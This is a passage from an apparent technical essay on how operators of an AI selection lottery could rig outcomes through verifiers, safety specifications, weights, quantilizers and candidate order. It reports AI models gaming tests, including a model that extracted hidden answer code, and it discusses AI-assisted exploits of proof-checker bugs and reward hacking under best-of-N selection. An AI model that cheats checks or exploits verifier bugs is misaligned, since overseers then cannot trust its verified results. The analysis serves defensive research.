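Adding the three lines gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no collision can happen in this case. The certificate consists of the multipliers 1, 1 and 1, one for each line. For a general set of conditions Ax ≤ b, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists what the checker has to confirm about the multipliers λ: that λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. A solver may need hours to find suitable multipliers for thousands of conditions, but the checker only multiplies, adds and compares. If it works in exact fractions, as *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes, rounding can't affect the check,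 and nobody has to trust the solver. (The deployed network still rounds, so the gap between the analysed network and the real one remains.)

Requiring a certificate also protects against solver bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check that could have invalidated safety proofs about cryptographic programs. A solver with such a bug can return a false result, but a sound checker will reject any certificate supplied for it.

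An operator could instead publish the list of verdicts before the draw and leave out the certificates. That would also stop anyone from changing the time limit afterwards. But outsiders could check the list only by running the verifier again, and if the solver is unstable, a rerun can produce different verdicts even when nobody has cheated. Anyone unhappy with the winner would then have a reasonable argument for reopening the selection.

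The main drawback of certificates is their size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the number of cases, and with it the size of the certificate, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The VNN-COMP organisers describe requiring such proofs from competitors as a longer-term goal. For now, certificates look more practical for plans and ordinary code than for large networks.

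### Who looked for a proof, and how hard

Even when every certificate on file is valid, outsiders can't tell from a missing one whether anyone tried hard to prove P6 safe. Suppose the solver succeeds on 30 per cent of the possible orderings of P6's conditions. An operator who dislikes P6 can try one ordering and will probably fail, while an operator who likes it can try ten and will succeed with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent.

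This choice comes before the draw, but it still changes the odds. Leaving P6 out raises P5's chance from 25/120, or about 21 per cent, to 25 per cent.

The operator can limit this by fixing the search effort before the candidates come in, with the same provers, settings and number of attempts for each. The operator could also accept certificates from anybody until a deadline, so that P6's supporters can do the work themselves. The second option seems better where the candidates are public, since it doesn't rely on the operator's diligence, but the checker then has to withstand files from people or AI systems trying to fool it.

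### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a computer-checked but false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about what happens when one keeps halving even numbers and turning each odd number n into 3n + 1. The proof, which Kumar produced with AI assistance, exploited a bug in the kernel of the proof assistant Lean, the part of the program that checks every proof. It also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that nanoda had a separate bug, which its maintainers had already fixed, but the proof passed a week-old version that still had it.

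Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers. Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed, and compares storing proofs for such a checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. Two days later, de Moura reported that a security-focused AI at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. This answers part of Paulson's objection, although testers were looking for these faults and nobody had relied on a false proof.

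The Collatz bug could be triggered only by code that sends a malformed definition directly to the kernel, so honest users were unlikely to encounter it. But in AI selection, a system that writes the plans and their proofs may well find such a bug if its training or search rewards it for passing the checker.

Lean's developers have since added four more kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. It checks the 2.5 million lines of Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds. A bug in the compiler could still undermine it, so the developers also made a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler. The current method for using outside kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects, some of which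 exceed 50 million lines.

An operator should commit to the complete checking program, including the part that prints the verdict, for instance by hashing its whole software environment. Even with a sound kernel, a fault elsewhere in the program can make a bad proof appear verified. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsense proof that appears with Lean's usual check marks because of a fault in how Lean splits up text, outside the kernel. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports a similar problem with a small checker that came with its own correctness proof. When the developers swapped two exit commands as a test, the altered checker still passed verification but printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The developers have since extended the proof to rule this out. If there are several checkers, the operator must also state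 in advance what happens when they disagree. Otherwise, the operator could choose which one to believe after the draw.

### When to upgrade

An operator who commits to an exact version also commits to its bugs. Lean (2026) fixed one kernel bug on 22 July and the Collatz bug six days later. Either bug could let a malicious program prove anything. In the release note for the second fix, Lean also urges users who may face malicious proofs to update nanoda. An operator who had committed to the 20 July version and followed the manifest exactly would have had to accept a fake safety proof, even though the way to write one was publicly known.

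The operator should upgrade before the draw, while the seed is still unknown. This means withdrawing the manifest, installing the fixed version, checking every certificate again and publishing a new manifest. Only a bug that surfaces after the draw forces the operator to either keep a verifier with a known flaw or change it when the winner is already known. A short gap between commitment and draw makes that less likely, though in the summer of 2026 even a gap of ten days could have spanned two serious fixes.

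Upgrading can change other verdicts as well. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website rechecking its 26 Lean proof files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but under the newest release two files no longer compiled, and for eight theorems in the other files Lean listed an axiom that the site's pages didn't mention. The theorems still meant the same thing, but a routine update like this could disqualify a safe plan under a rule that allows only certain axioms.

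An operator could therefore use the need to upgrade as an excuse to drop an unwelcome candidate. Publishing a rule before the candidates come in, such as "the latest stable release seven days before the draw", makes this harder. The rule should allow a later upgrade only for a published soundness bug.

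## The safety specification: thresholds, assumptions and definitions

Even with the verifier fixed, an operator can change the eligible list by changing what the verifier has to prove. Under the warehouse limit of 1.0 thousandths, the seed 595 selects P3. If the operator relaxes the limit to 1.2 after the draw, P4 passes with a bound of 1.1. P4 has a weight of 20 and comes right after P3, so it takes slots 60 to 79 and the total rises to 120. The winning slot moves from 59 to 71, so the lottery now selects P4, which has the worst bound of the six eligible plans.

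Outsiders would notice a new limit if the old one was public. They could easily miss other changes, because a specification has many parts that aren't in its headline.

### Behind the headline

"A collision probability of at most 1.0 thousandths" is short for something like this:

```
for every starting state s in S:
    P( collision within time T, starting from s, in world model W )  ≤  L
```

The headline gives only L. Someone also has to choose the time horizon T, the set of starting states S, the world model W with all its parameters, and the definition of a collision. If any of the numbers come from a sample of tests, someone has to choose a confidence level too.

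Shortening the time horizon can change the winner without changing the limit. If the certified bounds cover an eight-hour shift and the risk builds up evenly, P4's bound over seven hours is 1.1 × 7/8, or 0.96. P4 then passes and wins with seed 595, although the limit is still 1.0. An operator could easily find a technical reason for a shorter horizon. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) aimed for a guarantee over unlimited time, but the available tools couldn't handle the drone's dynamics, so it instead checks whether the drone reaches a goal region within a fixed time.

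Starting states and the world model can matter just as much. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a friendly competition among tools that verify neural-network controllers. One test problem, VerticalCAS, advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The specification requires a vertical separation of more than 100 feet at each of ten one-second steps, whichever of the permitted accelerations the pilot chooses. Some tools can't check every choice efficiently, so the organisers let them assume either that the pilot always takes the middle option or that the pilot always takes the worst one. A tool called CORA gave these verdicts:

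| Starting climb rate (feet per second) | Pilot takes the middle option | Pilot takes the worst option |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | verified | verified |
| −22.5 | verified | violated |
| −25.5 | violated | violated |
| −28.5 | violated | violated |

The controller is the same in all eight cases. At −22.5, the verdict depends on an assumption about the pilot. An operator who wanted the controller to pass could also drop the three steeper descents from the set of starting states. In another problem, where a cart has to balance a pole, CORA succeeded only after its developers cut the range of each of the four starting values to 40 per cent, which leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent, of the original set by volume. The results table marks this success with a tick and an asterisk, but a verifier that outputs only "pass" would not show that the set had been reduced.

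For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model that allows a set of possible behaviours and a verifier that checks every one. This removes the need to choose between a middle case and the worst case, but someone still has to decide which behaviours belong in the set.

Definitions are harder to spot because they often sit in another file. If the warehouse specification imports its definition of "collision" from a software library, a library update that ignores contact below 0.1 metres per second can change the eligible list even though the specification's own text stays the same. Mathematicians have a similar problem when they translate published theorems into formal language. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) report in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* that papers often leave experts to infer which definition is meant,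 such as which of several kinds of solution to a differential equation. The team wrote 50 formal statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each in depth, but AI audits then found mistakes in 11. These mistakes got past careful reviewers even though nobody had anything to gain from them, which suggests that an operator who wanted a slightly wrong definition could get one through too.

The confidence level matters when a bound rests on test results. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, bound the chance that an AI agent breaks a security policy when its tools sometimes fail. They take each tool's failure rate from tests and add a margin for luck, using a standard formula called the Clopper–Pearson interval. For a tool that never fails in N tests, the upper bound simplifies to

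```
u = 1 − α^(1/N)        where 1 − α is the confidence level
```

Suppose the robot's person detector makes no mistakes in 4,000 tests. Its failure rate is then at most 0.75 per thousand at 95 per cent confidence and at most 1.15 per thousand at 99 per cent confidence. Both confidence levels are conventional, but the detector meets a limit of 1.0 per thousand only at the 95 per cent level.

A specification also has to state whether its limit applies to each risk separately or to all of them together. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an agent is about to send material from two messages to an outside service. A classifier estimates a 0.45 chance that the first message is sensitive and a 0.25 chance that the second is. Both messages pass a limit of 0.50 per message. If the limit applies to the chance that at least one is sensitive, whether the agent may send the material depends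 on how the two risks are related. The combined chance is 0.59 if they are independent, 0.70 if they never occur together, and 0.45 if the second message is sensitive only when the first is. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume the worst case unless they have information about the correlation.

### Tightening the limit

Tightening a limit after the draw can change who wins, just as relaxing it can, even though tightening looks careful and relaxing looks suspicious. If the operator lowers the limit from 1.0 to 0.8, P2 and P7 drop out and the total falls to 55. The seed 595 now gives slot 32, which belongs to P5. P3 loses even though its bound of 0.7 meets the stricter limit, because removing P2 and P7 moved the slots and shrank the total.

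| Limit | Eligible plans | Total weight | Slot for seed 595 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | P1 | 10 | 5 | P1 |
| 0.65 | P1, P5 | 35 | 20 | P5 |
| 0.8 | P1, P3, P5 | 55 | 32 | P5 |
| 0.92 | P1, P2, P3, P5 | 85 | 50 | P3 |
| 1.0 | P1, P2, P3, P5, P7 | 100 | 59 | P3 |
| 1.2 | P1, P2, P3, P4, P5, P7 | 120 | 71 | P4 |

With this seed, an operator who can still set the limit can choose among four winners, and can make P1 or P5 win through a change that sounds like extra caution.

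Removing a single plan can be enough to change the winner. A limit of 0.92 excludes only P7, the last plan on the list, which would have won on 150 of the 1,000 seeds. On another 195 seeds, the winner changes from one plan that stays eligible to another, and on 177 of those the new winner has a worse bound than the old one. With seed 450, for example, the stricter limit replaces P3, whose bound is 0.7, with P2, whose bound is 0.9. A stricter limit therefore makes the list safer but can make the winning plan less safe. If a real hazard comes to light after the draw, the operator needs a veto rule written in advance, not a new limit.

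### Outcome switching in medical trials

Medicine has good data on what people do when they can still change their criteria for success. Researchers running a clinical trial should register its outcomes, the measurements by which they will judge the treatment, beforehand. Otherwise they could measure many things and report only the ones that came out well.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared registered and reported outcomes for every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. Of 67 trials, 58 (87 per cent) had discrepancies that called for a correction letter. The trial reports correctly gave 76 per cent of the 97 primary outcomes, the ones that matter most, and 55 per cent of the 818 secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without saying that these were new, more than five per trial. The researchers counted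 any openly declared change as correct, so these figures don't include honest amendments. (They added two outcomes to their own study, and declared them.)

The study didn't assess motives, and some of the discrepancies may be carelessness. But Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which eight studies examined the direction of the changes. Switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

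Registration left a dated public record, but it failed here because few people compared the record with the report. All five journals had endorsed the relevant reporting standard, yet they published only 23 of the 58 correction letters, and two of them rejected every letter. Checking one trial took between one and seven hours because someone had to decide whether two differently worded passages described the same measurement. An AI lottery is easier to check because a computer can compare two hashes instantly and without judgement. The lottery still needs somebody to run the comparison, and a rule that a mismatch voids the result.

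### Movable criteria in AI evaluations

When nobody can write a formal specification, as for most chatbots, an operator may want to describe safety in ordinary words and have a language model judge the candidates. Dalrymple and colleagues put this kind of specification at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 7. Recent experiments indicate how much it leaves undefined.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six language models' answers to 400 potentially harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the same answers under twelve differently worded prompts, all with the same definition of harm. For the most affected model, DeepSeek V3, the share of answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent. Rewording the prompt without changing its structure moved this share by up to 20.1 percentage points.

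Suppose a lottery admitted any model with at most 20 per cent harmful answers. By Zhang's figures, the twelve prompts would produce four different lists of eligible models, each containing three to six models. DeepSeek V3 would qualify under only three prompts, while GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points and it would qualify under all twelve. Zhang had no human verdicts for comparison, so the experiment can't show which prompt is most accurate.

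Writing the definition of safety more carefully may not solve this. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 such judges, which seldom changed their verdicts when the written definition departed from what they already treated as unsafe. The two studies suggest that verdicts depend too little on the stated definition and can shift considerably with incidental wording. An operator who uses a judge therefore has to commit to the exact model and prompt, because the definition alone doesn't determine the result.

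Rules about which results to count can matter even more. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule, and over 270 hours if it counts as success. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, METR considers neither figure a reliable measure of the model's abilities. If a lottery excluded models with a horizon above 100 hours, this model would be eligible only if cheating counted as failure, and the lottery's headline would probably not mention that rule.

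Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing whether language models, like people, let an irrelevant number influence their estimates. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Part of that spread is legitimate, because the versions included different models and questions, but they also treated outliers differently, a kind of choice readers rarely see. Vaccaro wants researchers to register the judge's prompt and version, the decision threshold and the exclusion rules before collecting data.

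Expert review after the fact is a poor substitute. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents assigned different personas analysed the same data and often reached opposite conclusions, in line with their personas' beliefs. An AI reviewer approved the methods in 86 per cent of their reports, and a majority of human experts approved those in 78 per cent. The paper proposes having agents run many plausible analyses and estimate how often one gives a result as extreme as the reported one. Outsiders could adapt this to a lottery by having agents write many specifications from the same headline and counting how often each candidate wins.

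### A fixed specification can still be wrong

Committing to the specification before the draw stops the operator from choosing one to suit the seed, but it doesn't ensure that the specification is adequate. If the warehouse specification covers only collisions between robots and people, a plan that parks a robot across the fire exit can pass with a valid proof and be deployed, even if everyone follows the procedure exactly.

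*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three things that are easily confused: the statement a proof checker has accepted, the theorem in the published paper, and the achievement advertised in the announcement. A formal proof supports only the first, and only relative to the definitions, imported results and axioms it relies on. The equivalents for an AI lottery are the formal specification, its explanation in ordinary language, and the public claim that the chosen system is safe.

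The gap between the first two can be wide. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited 161 programming tasks, each with a prose description and a human-written formal specification. They found errors in 80 of the specifications, and the creators of the tasks accepted every finding. In fifteen of the errors, the writer put "P and Q" but meant "if P, then Q". In the warehouse, "if a person is within two metres, the robot moves slowly" would become "a person is within two metres and the robot moves slowly". That is false whenever the aisle is empty, so every plan would fail.

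That mistake would be found quickly. Errors that make a specification too weak are more dangerous because proofs still succeed. The three AI systems in the audit proved programs correct against 34, 33 and 24 of the faulty specifications. Attempting the proofs exposed only about half of the faults. Sosso and colleagues found most of them by having an AI write a second specification from the same prose and trying to prove the two equivalent. An operator could do this before committing, using several independent writers, and investigate every disagreement.

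This kind of testing conflicts somewhat with early commitment. The operator should fix the specification before the candidates come in, but flaws often show up only when people try it on real plans. A reasonable compromise is to test it on old or invented plans that won't enter the draw. The operator should also publish how many versions it tried. Vaccaro's template includes the same disclosure for researchers' prompts.

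### What the commitment has to cover

The operator should commit to the exact file of formal text that the verifier reads, not a readable copy of it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a reviewer's objection to a formula in one of OpenAI's proofs. Software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The reviewers later withdrew the objection. The same error in a safety specification would reverse the requirement.

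The commitment also has to cover everything the formal text refers to, including each imported library at an exact version, the world model, and the data used to estimate the model's parameters. Some specifications use a neural network to recognise a concept such as "person", and the network's weights are then part of the definition. The file should give constants as exact values with units, such as a limit of 1/1000 per eight-hour shift. It should also state the set of starting states, the confidence level, and whether a bound exactly equal to the limit passes.

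Finally, the manifest should state that the formal text prevails over any explanation in prose. Sosso and colleagues found 13 tasks whose formal specification was sound but whose description allowed another valid reading, most often about what should happen at the edge of the permitted inputs. If the prose had equal standing, an operator could wait for the seed and then argue for whichever reading gave the better winner. Under this rule, mistakes in the formal text also prevail, and the audit by Sosso and colleagues suggests that such mistakes are common, so the operator may have to abandon a draw. That is still better than letting someone who already knows the seed decide what the specification means.

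## The weighting distribution

A fixed verifier and safety specification determine which plans are eligible, but not how likely each is to win. Suppose the warehouse operator lowers P1's weight from 10 to 8 after the seed 595 is drawn. The total falls to 98, and 595 × 98 / 1000 is 58.31, so the winning slot is 58. P3 now ends at slot 57 and slot 58 belongs to P5, so the operator has moved the win from P3 to P5 without changing either plan's weight.

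### Weights as lengths on a line

The slots work like a line divided into stretches, one for each plan, with each stretch as long as its plan's weight. The seed marks a point on the line, here 59.5 per cent of the way along. Changing one weight shifts every later stretch and changes the line's length, so the marked point moves too.

| Plan | Winning seeds if P1 has weight 10 | Winning seeds if P1 has weight 8 |
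|---|---|---|
| P1 | 000–099 | 000–081 |
| P2 | 100–399 | 082–387 |
| P3 | 400–599 | 388–591 |
| P5 | 600–849 | 592–846 |
| P7 | 850–999 | 847–999 |

The winner changes on 41 of the 1,000 seeds, and on 23 of those P1 is neither the old winner nor the new one.

Even the weight of the last plan, P7, can change the winner. Raising it from 15 to 16, a change few outsiders would question, makes the line 101 slots long. The other plans keep their slots because none of them comes after P7, but the winning slot moves to 60, which again gives the win to P5.

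Such small changes work only when the seed falls near a boundary, as 595 does. For P2 to win with this seed while the other weights stay the same, its weight would have to rise from 30 to 79.

### Quantilizers

The warehouse weights have so far been arbitrary. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a way to derive them. It needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action if nobody were optimising, a utility score for each action, and a fraction q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines the quantilizer as ranking the actions by utility, keeping the best ones until their base probabilities add up to q, and then drawing among these in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 it follows the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it always takes the top-scoring action.

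Suppose the warehouse weights are the base distribution and the utility score is the number of packages moved per hour: 60 for P7, 55 for P3, 50 for P5, 45 for P2 and 40 for P1. With q = 0.6, the quantilizer keeps P7, P3 and P5, whose weights of 15, 20 and 25 add up to 60.

| q | Plans kept | Total weight | Slot for seed 595 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1, P2, P3, P5, P7 | 100 | 59 | P3 |
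| 0.9 | P2, P3, P5, P7 | 90 | 53 | P5 |
| 0.6 | P3, P5, P7 | 60 | 35 | P5 |
| 0.35 | P3, P7 | 35 | 20 | P7 |
| 0.15 | P7 | 15 | 8 | P7 |

An operator who can still set q after the draw can choose among three winners. (The operator also needs a rule for ties at the cut: Carey orders tied actions arbitrarily, while *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shares the remaining probability among them in proportion to the base distribution.)

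### The limit on expected cost

A quantilizer limits the harm from flaws in the utility score. Suppose each action a has a hidden cost c(a), zero or more, that the score misses. Nobody knows the individual costs, but their average C under the base distribution γ is tolerable, perhaps because people have acted this way for years without a disaster. The quantilizer divides the probabilities of the actions it keeps by q and drops the rest. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, and the expected cost can't grow by more than that factor either:

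```
Q(a)  ≤  γ(a) / q                 for every action a

expected cost  =  Σ Q(a) c(a)  ≤  Σ γ(a) c(a) / q  =  C / q
```

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that under the base distribution, and with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times. For example, suppose a catastrophic action has the highest score and a one in a thousand chance under the base distribution. An agent that maximises the score would take it every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would take it at most 1 per cent of the time.

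The costs must not be negative, so the score may miss harms but not benefits. Carey shows that the guarantee fails if the hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. The base distribution could then contain many gambles whose hidden gains and losses cancel out on average, and the losing ones might happen to score higher.

In an AI lottery, a verifier and repeated draws can both make the factor larger. If only half of the base distribution passes the verifier, each eligible candidate's probability doubles before quantilization, so for q = 0.1 the factor relative to the original distribution is 20 instead of 10. If the operator draws twice and the harm depends on the combination of results, the factors multiply, which gives 100 even without the verifier. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

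### From 1/q to M/q

The factor 1/q assumes that the operator runs one fixed procedure. There seems to be no published version for an operator with post-draw choices, but the same reasoning gives one. Suppose the operator has M variants, all fully specified before the draw. Each is a quantilizer with the same γ and q, though they may differ in their utility scores, the order of the list or the seed-to-choice mapping. After the draw, the operator presents one of them as the real procedure. As with the Mp limit, the chance that action a is the result is at most the sum of its chances under the separate variants:

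```
P(result is a)  ≤  Q₁(a) + Q₂(a) + … + Q_M(a)  ≤  M γ(a) / q

expected cost   ≤  M C / q
```

With q = 0.1 and 32 variants, the factor rises from 10 to 320. The catastrophic action, which has a base probability of one in a thousand, could then occur up to 32 per cent of the time. If the variants were independent and each picked that action 1 per cent of the time, an operator who wanted it would get it on 27.5 per cent of draws.

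A more cautious q can't make up for this, because even drawing straight from the base distribution (q = 1) leaves a factor of 32.

An operator who doesn't want the harm still raises the risk by looking at all 32 results and taking the one with the highest utility score, because this brings back the optimisation that the quantilizer was supposed to limit.

The factor M/q also applies only if every variant uses the same base distribution. If they use different ones, the limit becomes the sum of each variant's average cost divided by its q. This is still at most MC/q if all the base distributions have an average cost of at most C and all the variants use the same q. But a single bad distribution can make the guarantee worthless. Suppose 31 of 32 base distributions give the catastrophic action a probability of 0.1 per cent and the last gives it 20 per cent. With q = 0.1, if that action has the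 highest score, a quantilizer using the last distribution takes it every time, and the operator can always present that variant.

Leaving only q uncommitted does less damage, but still a lot. If the operator can choose q from 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 after the draw, the 1/q factors add up to 2 + 10 + 100 = 112.

### Where a trusted base distribution comes from

The guarantee is only as good as the claim that C is small. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, find it appealing that this claim doesn't require trust in any single action. They compare it to picking at random from a big heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. They leave open where such a distribution would come from, how to estimate its average error, and how to decide what risk is acceptable. They also worry that people will be tempted to lower q, because doing so seems to improve performance while the risk grows,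 possibly until a sudden failure. Fixing q before the draw prevents the operator from adjusting it for a particular seed, but the operator still has to find a sensible value.

The base distribution could come from human behaviour. In the warehouse, it could reflect how often human dispatchers chose each plan over the past year. Carey tried something similar with recordings of people playing three simulated games in which the AI's score differed from the real goal. In one game, a robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored for leaning forward.

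The quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximise the misleading score in all three games. They clearly did better than imitating people only in the hopping game with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was video pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey points out that the quantilizers had only samples of human play, not the distribution itself, and that they imitated the best samples imperfectly.

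For tasks that people have never done, there may be no human record to use. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model, a program trained to produce new examples like those in its training data, but expresses doubts about the benefit. An operator using this method would have to commit to the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the source of the random numbers that generate the candidates. Otherwise, the operator could generate a thousand candidate lists and keep the most convenient one.

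### Copies as extra weight

An operator can also alter the odds without changing any weight, by entering a favourite more than once. Educated Guesswork describes a tax office that wants to audit a taxpayer called Alice Atlanta. To protect privacy, the office publishes a commitment for each taxpayer, made with a fresh secret, and draws among the commitments. It can fill most of the list with commitments to Alice, and nobody can tell because they all look different. The post proposes a verifiable random function, which turns each name into exactly one coded value and provides a proof that the value is correct. A repeated name then shows up as a repeated value.

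Repeated entries can also be a legitimate way to set weights. An office that wants to audit rich people twice as often as others can give each rich person two numbered entries. Small differences in weight take many entries, since a 1 per cent difference requires 101 entries for one person and 100 for another.

Near-copies are harder to handle because each is a different plan. With equal weights, each of the five eligible plans has a 20 per cent chance of being drawn. If P5's supporters submit three more versions whose routes differ by a centimetre, and all three pass, the four versions of P5 together have a 50 per cent chance. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) study the same problem in social media feeds, where someone posts many variations of one message, in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*. They argue that no similarity threshold reliably separates copies from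 independent posts.

They therefore average over many thresholds instead of choosing one. For a given radius r, one of their methods links any two items at most r apart and groups items that have identical links. It gives every group the same total weight, split equally among the group's items. It then averages each item's weight over all radii up to a maximum.

Suppose the distance between two plans is the average gap between their routes, and the maximum radius is 1 metre. Suppose also that the four P5 versions are all 1 centimetre apart, and that every other plan is more than a metre from all the rest. For 99 per cent of the radii, the four versions form one group with 20 per cent of the weight. For the remaining 1 per cent, they count separately and together get 50 per cent. Their average combined weight is 20.3 per cent, and even a million copies would raise it only to about 20.8 per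 cent.

This means the operator also has to fix the distance measure, the maximum radius and the formula before the draw. Berriaud and colleagues leave the distance measure open, but say that people should choose it transparently and by agreement. The formula matters too. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), on learning from human preferences, also makes near-copies share weight but uses different geometry. Berriaud and Wattenhofer object in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) that this method can give close neighbours very different weights.

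Merging copies is a mistake when the candidates are genuine samples from a trusted base distribution, because the number of copies shows how common each plan is. Suppose 90 of 100 samples are the same ordinary plan and the other ten are each a different unusual plan. Merging the copies and giving the eleven plans equal weights cuts the ordinary plan's chance from 90 to 9 per cent and raises each unusual plan's chance from 1 to 9 per cent. This multiplies the risk from unusual plans by about nine before the quantilizer runs.

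### Equal or informative weights

Equal weights leave an operator less to adjust because there are no scores, scoring model or q. The operator must still decide what to weight equally, such as each plan, each design team or each group of similar plans. The main drawback is that equal weights do not reflect any evidence that one eligible candidate is better than another.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of this in simulated robot tasks. At each decision, an AI model proposed 75 movements, and a simulator with deliberate errors scored them for safety and progress. The robot then drew one movement with probability proportional to exp(β × score / σ), where σ is a fixed scale. When β = 0, all movements are equally likely, and when β is very large, the robot always selects the movement with the top score.

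| Error in the scoring simulator | Equal weights | Best moderate β | Always the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 43.8% | 53.0% (β = 16) | 48.7% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 43.8% | 52.2% (β = 8) | 47.8% |
| Noise in object positions | 43.8% | 45.8% (β = 2) | 44.5% |

The percentages are the share of attempts in which the robot finished its task without a safety violation. With 600 attempts per setting, the gap between a moderate β and the top score could be partly luck, but the eight- or nine-point improvement over equal weights in the first two rows is probably real. The best β depends on the kind of error, so an operator could defend 2, 8 or 16 equally well after the draw.

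Scores can also make a selection less safe than equal weights would. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that filter a language model's answers for safety and then return the one that a separate reward model scores highest. With one answer per request, a second safety classifier judged 9.1 per cent of the answers that passed the filter to be unsafe. With the same answers and filter, taking the top-scoring answer out of up to 256 raised this to 13.4 per cent with one reward model and lowered it to 6.8 per cent with another. The manifest should therefore include the reward model as well as the scores.

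Wachi and colleagues also derive a limit on how much any weighting can amplify the filter's mistakes. If equal weights would pick a wrongly accepted candidate with probability κ, then a weighting w over n candidates picks one with probability at most

```
κ + √( (K − 1) κ (1 − κ) )        where K = n × Σ w(a)²
```

Suppose one of the five eligible warehouse plans is unsafe, so κ is 20 per cent. The original weights give K = 1.125, which limits the chance of drawing the unsafe plan to about 34 per cent. The true worst case is 30 per cent, which occurs if the unsafe plan is P2. Equal weights give K = 1, which keeps the chance at 20 per cent but can't bring it lower.

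Equal weights seem the better default when outsiders distrust the operator or nobody has tested the scores. Informative weights are worth the extra complexity if the scores have predicted real results for earlier candidates and the operator fixes the scoring model before the new candidates come in.

### Putting the weights on record

The operator must also choose how to round the weights to whole numbers. Suppose each plan is weighted by 1 divided by its certified bound, so that plans with lower bounds get more. Out of 100 slots, the exact shares for P1, P2, P3, P5 and P7 are then 32.22, 14.32, 18.41, 21.48 and 13.57. Rounding each to the nearest whole number uses only 99 slots, and rounding down uses 98. Rounding down and then giving the two remaining slots to the plans with the largest fractions, P7 and P5, uses all 100. On 40 of the 1,000 seeds, these three methods do not all produce the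 same winner.

The operator can settle this by publishing the final weights as whole numbers before the draw. If verification isn't finished by then, every candidate needs a weight, including those that may fail it, and the operator has to state in the manifest how a quantilizer's cut changes when a candidate drops out.

Committing only the final weights would stop the operator from choosing the outcome after the draw, but it wouldn't show whether the operator had tilted the weights towards a favourite beforehand. To check that, outsiders need to recompute the weights from the base distribution, the utility scores, the exact model that produced those scores, q, the rounding rule and the rule for copies. The operator should fix the rules, the scoring model and q before seeing the candidates, then add the scores and final weights once the list of candidates is complete.

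## Candidate order and tie-breaking

The list of slots depends on the order of the plans as well as on which plans are eligible and their weights. For example, the seed 595 gives slot 59. That slot belongs to P3 if the plans are in numerical order, but to P2 if the operator lists the same five plans by certified bound, lowest first.

| Order of the list | Sequence | Holder of slot 59 |
|---|---|---|
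| By number | P1, P2, P3, P5, P7 | P3 |
| By certified bound, lowest first | P1, P5, P3, P2, P7 | P2 |
| By packages per hour, highest first | P7, P3, P5, P2, P1 | P5 |
| By weight, lightest first | P1, P7, P3, P5, P2 | P5 |

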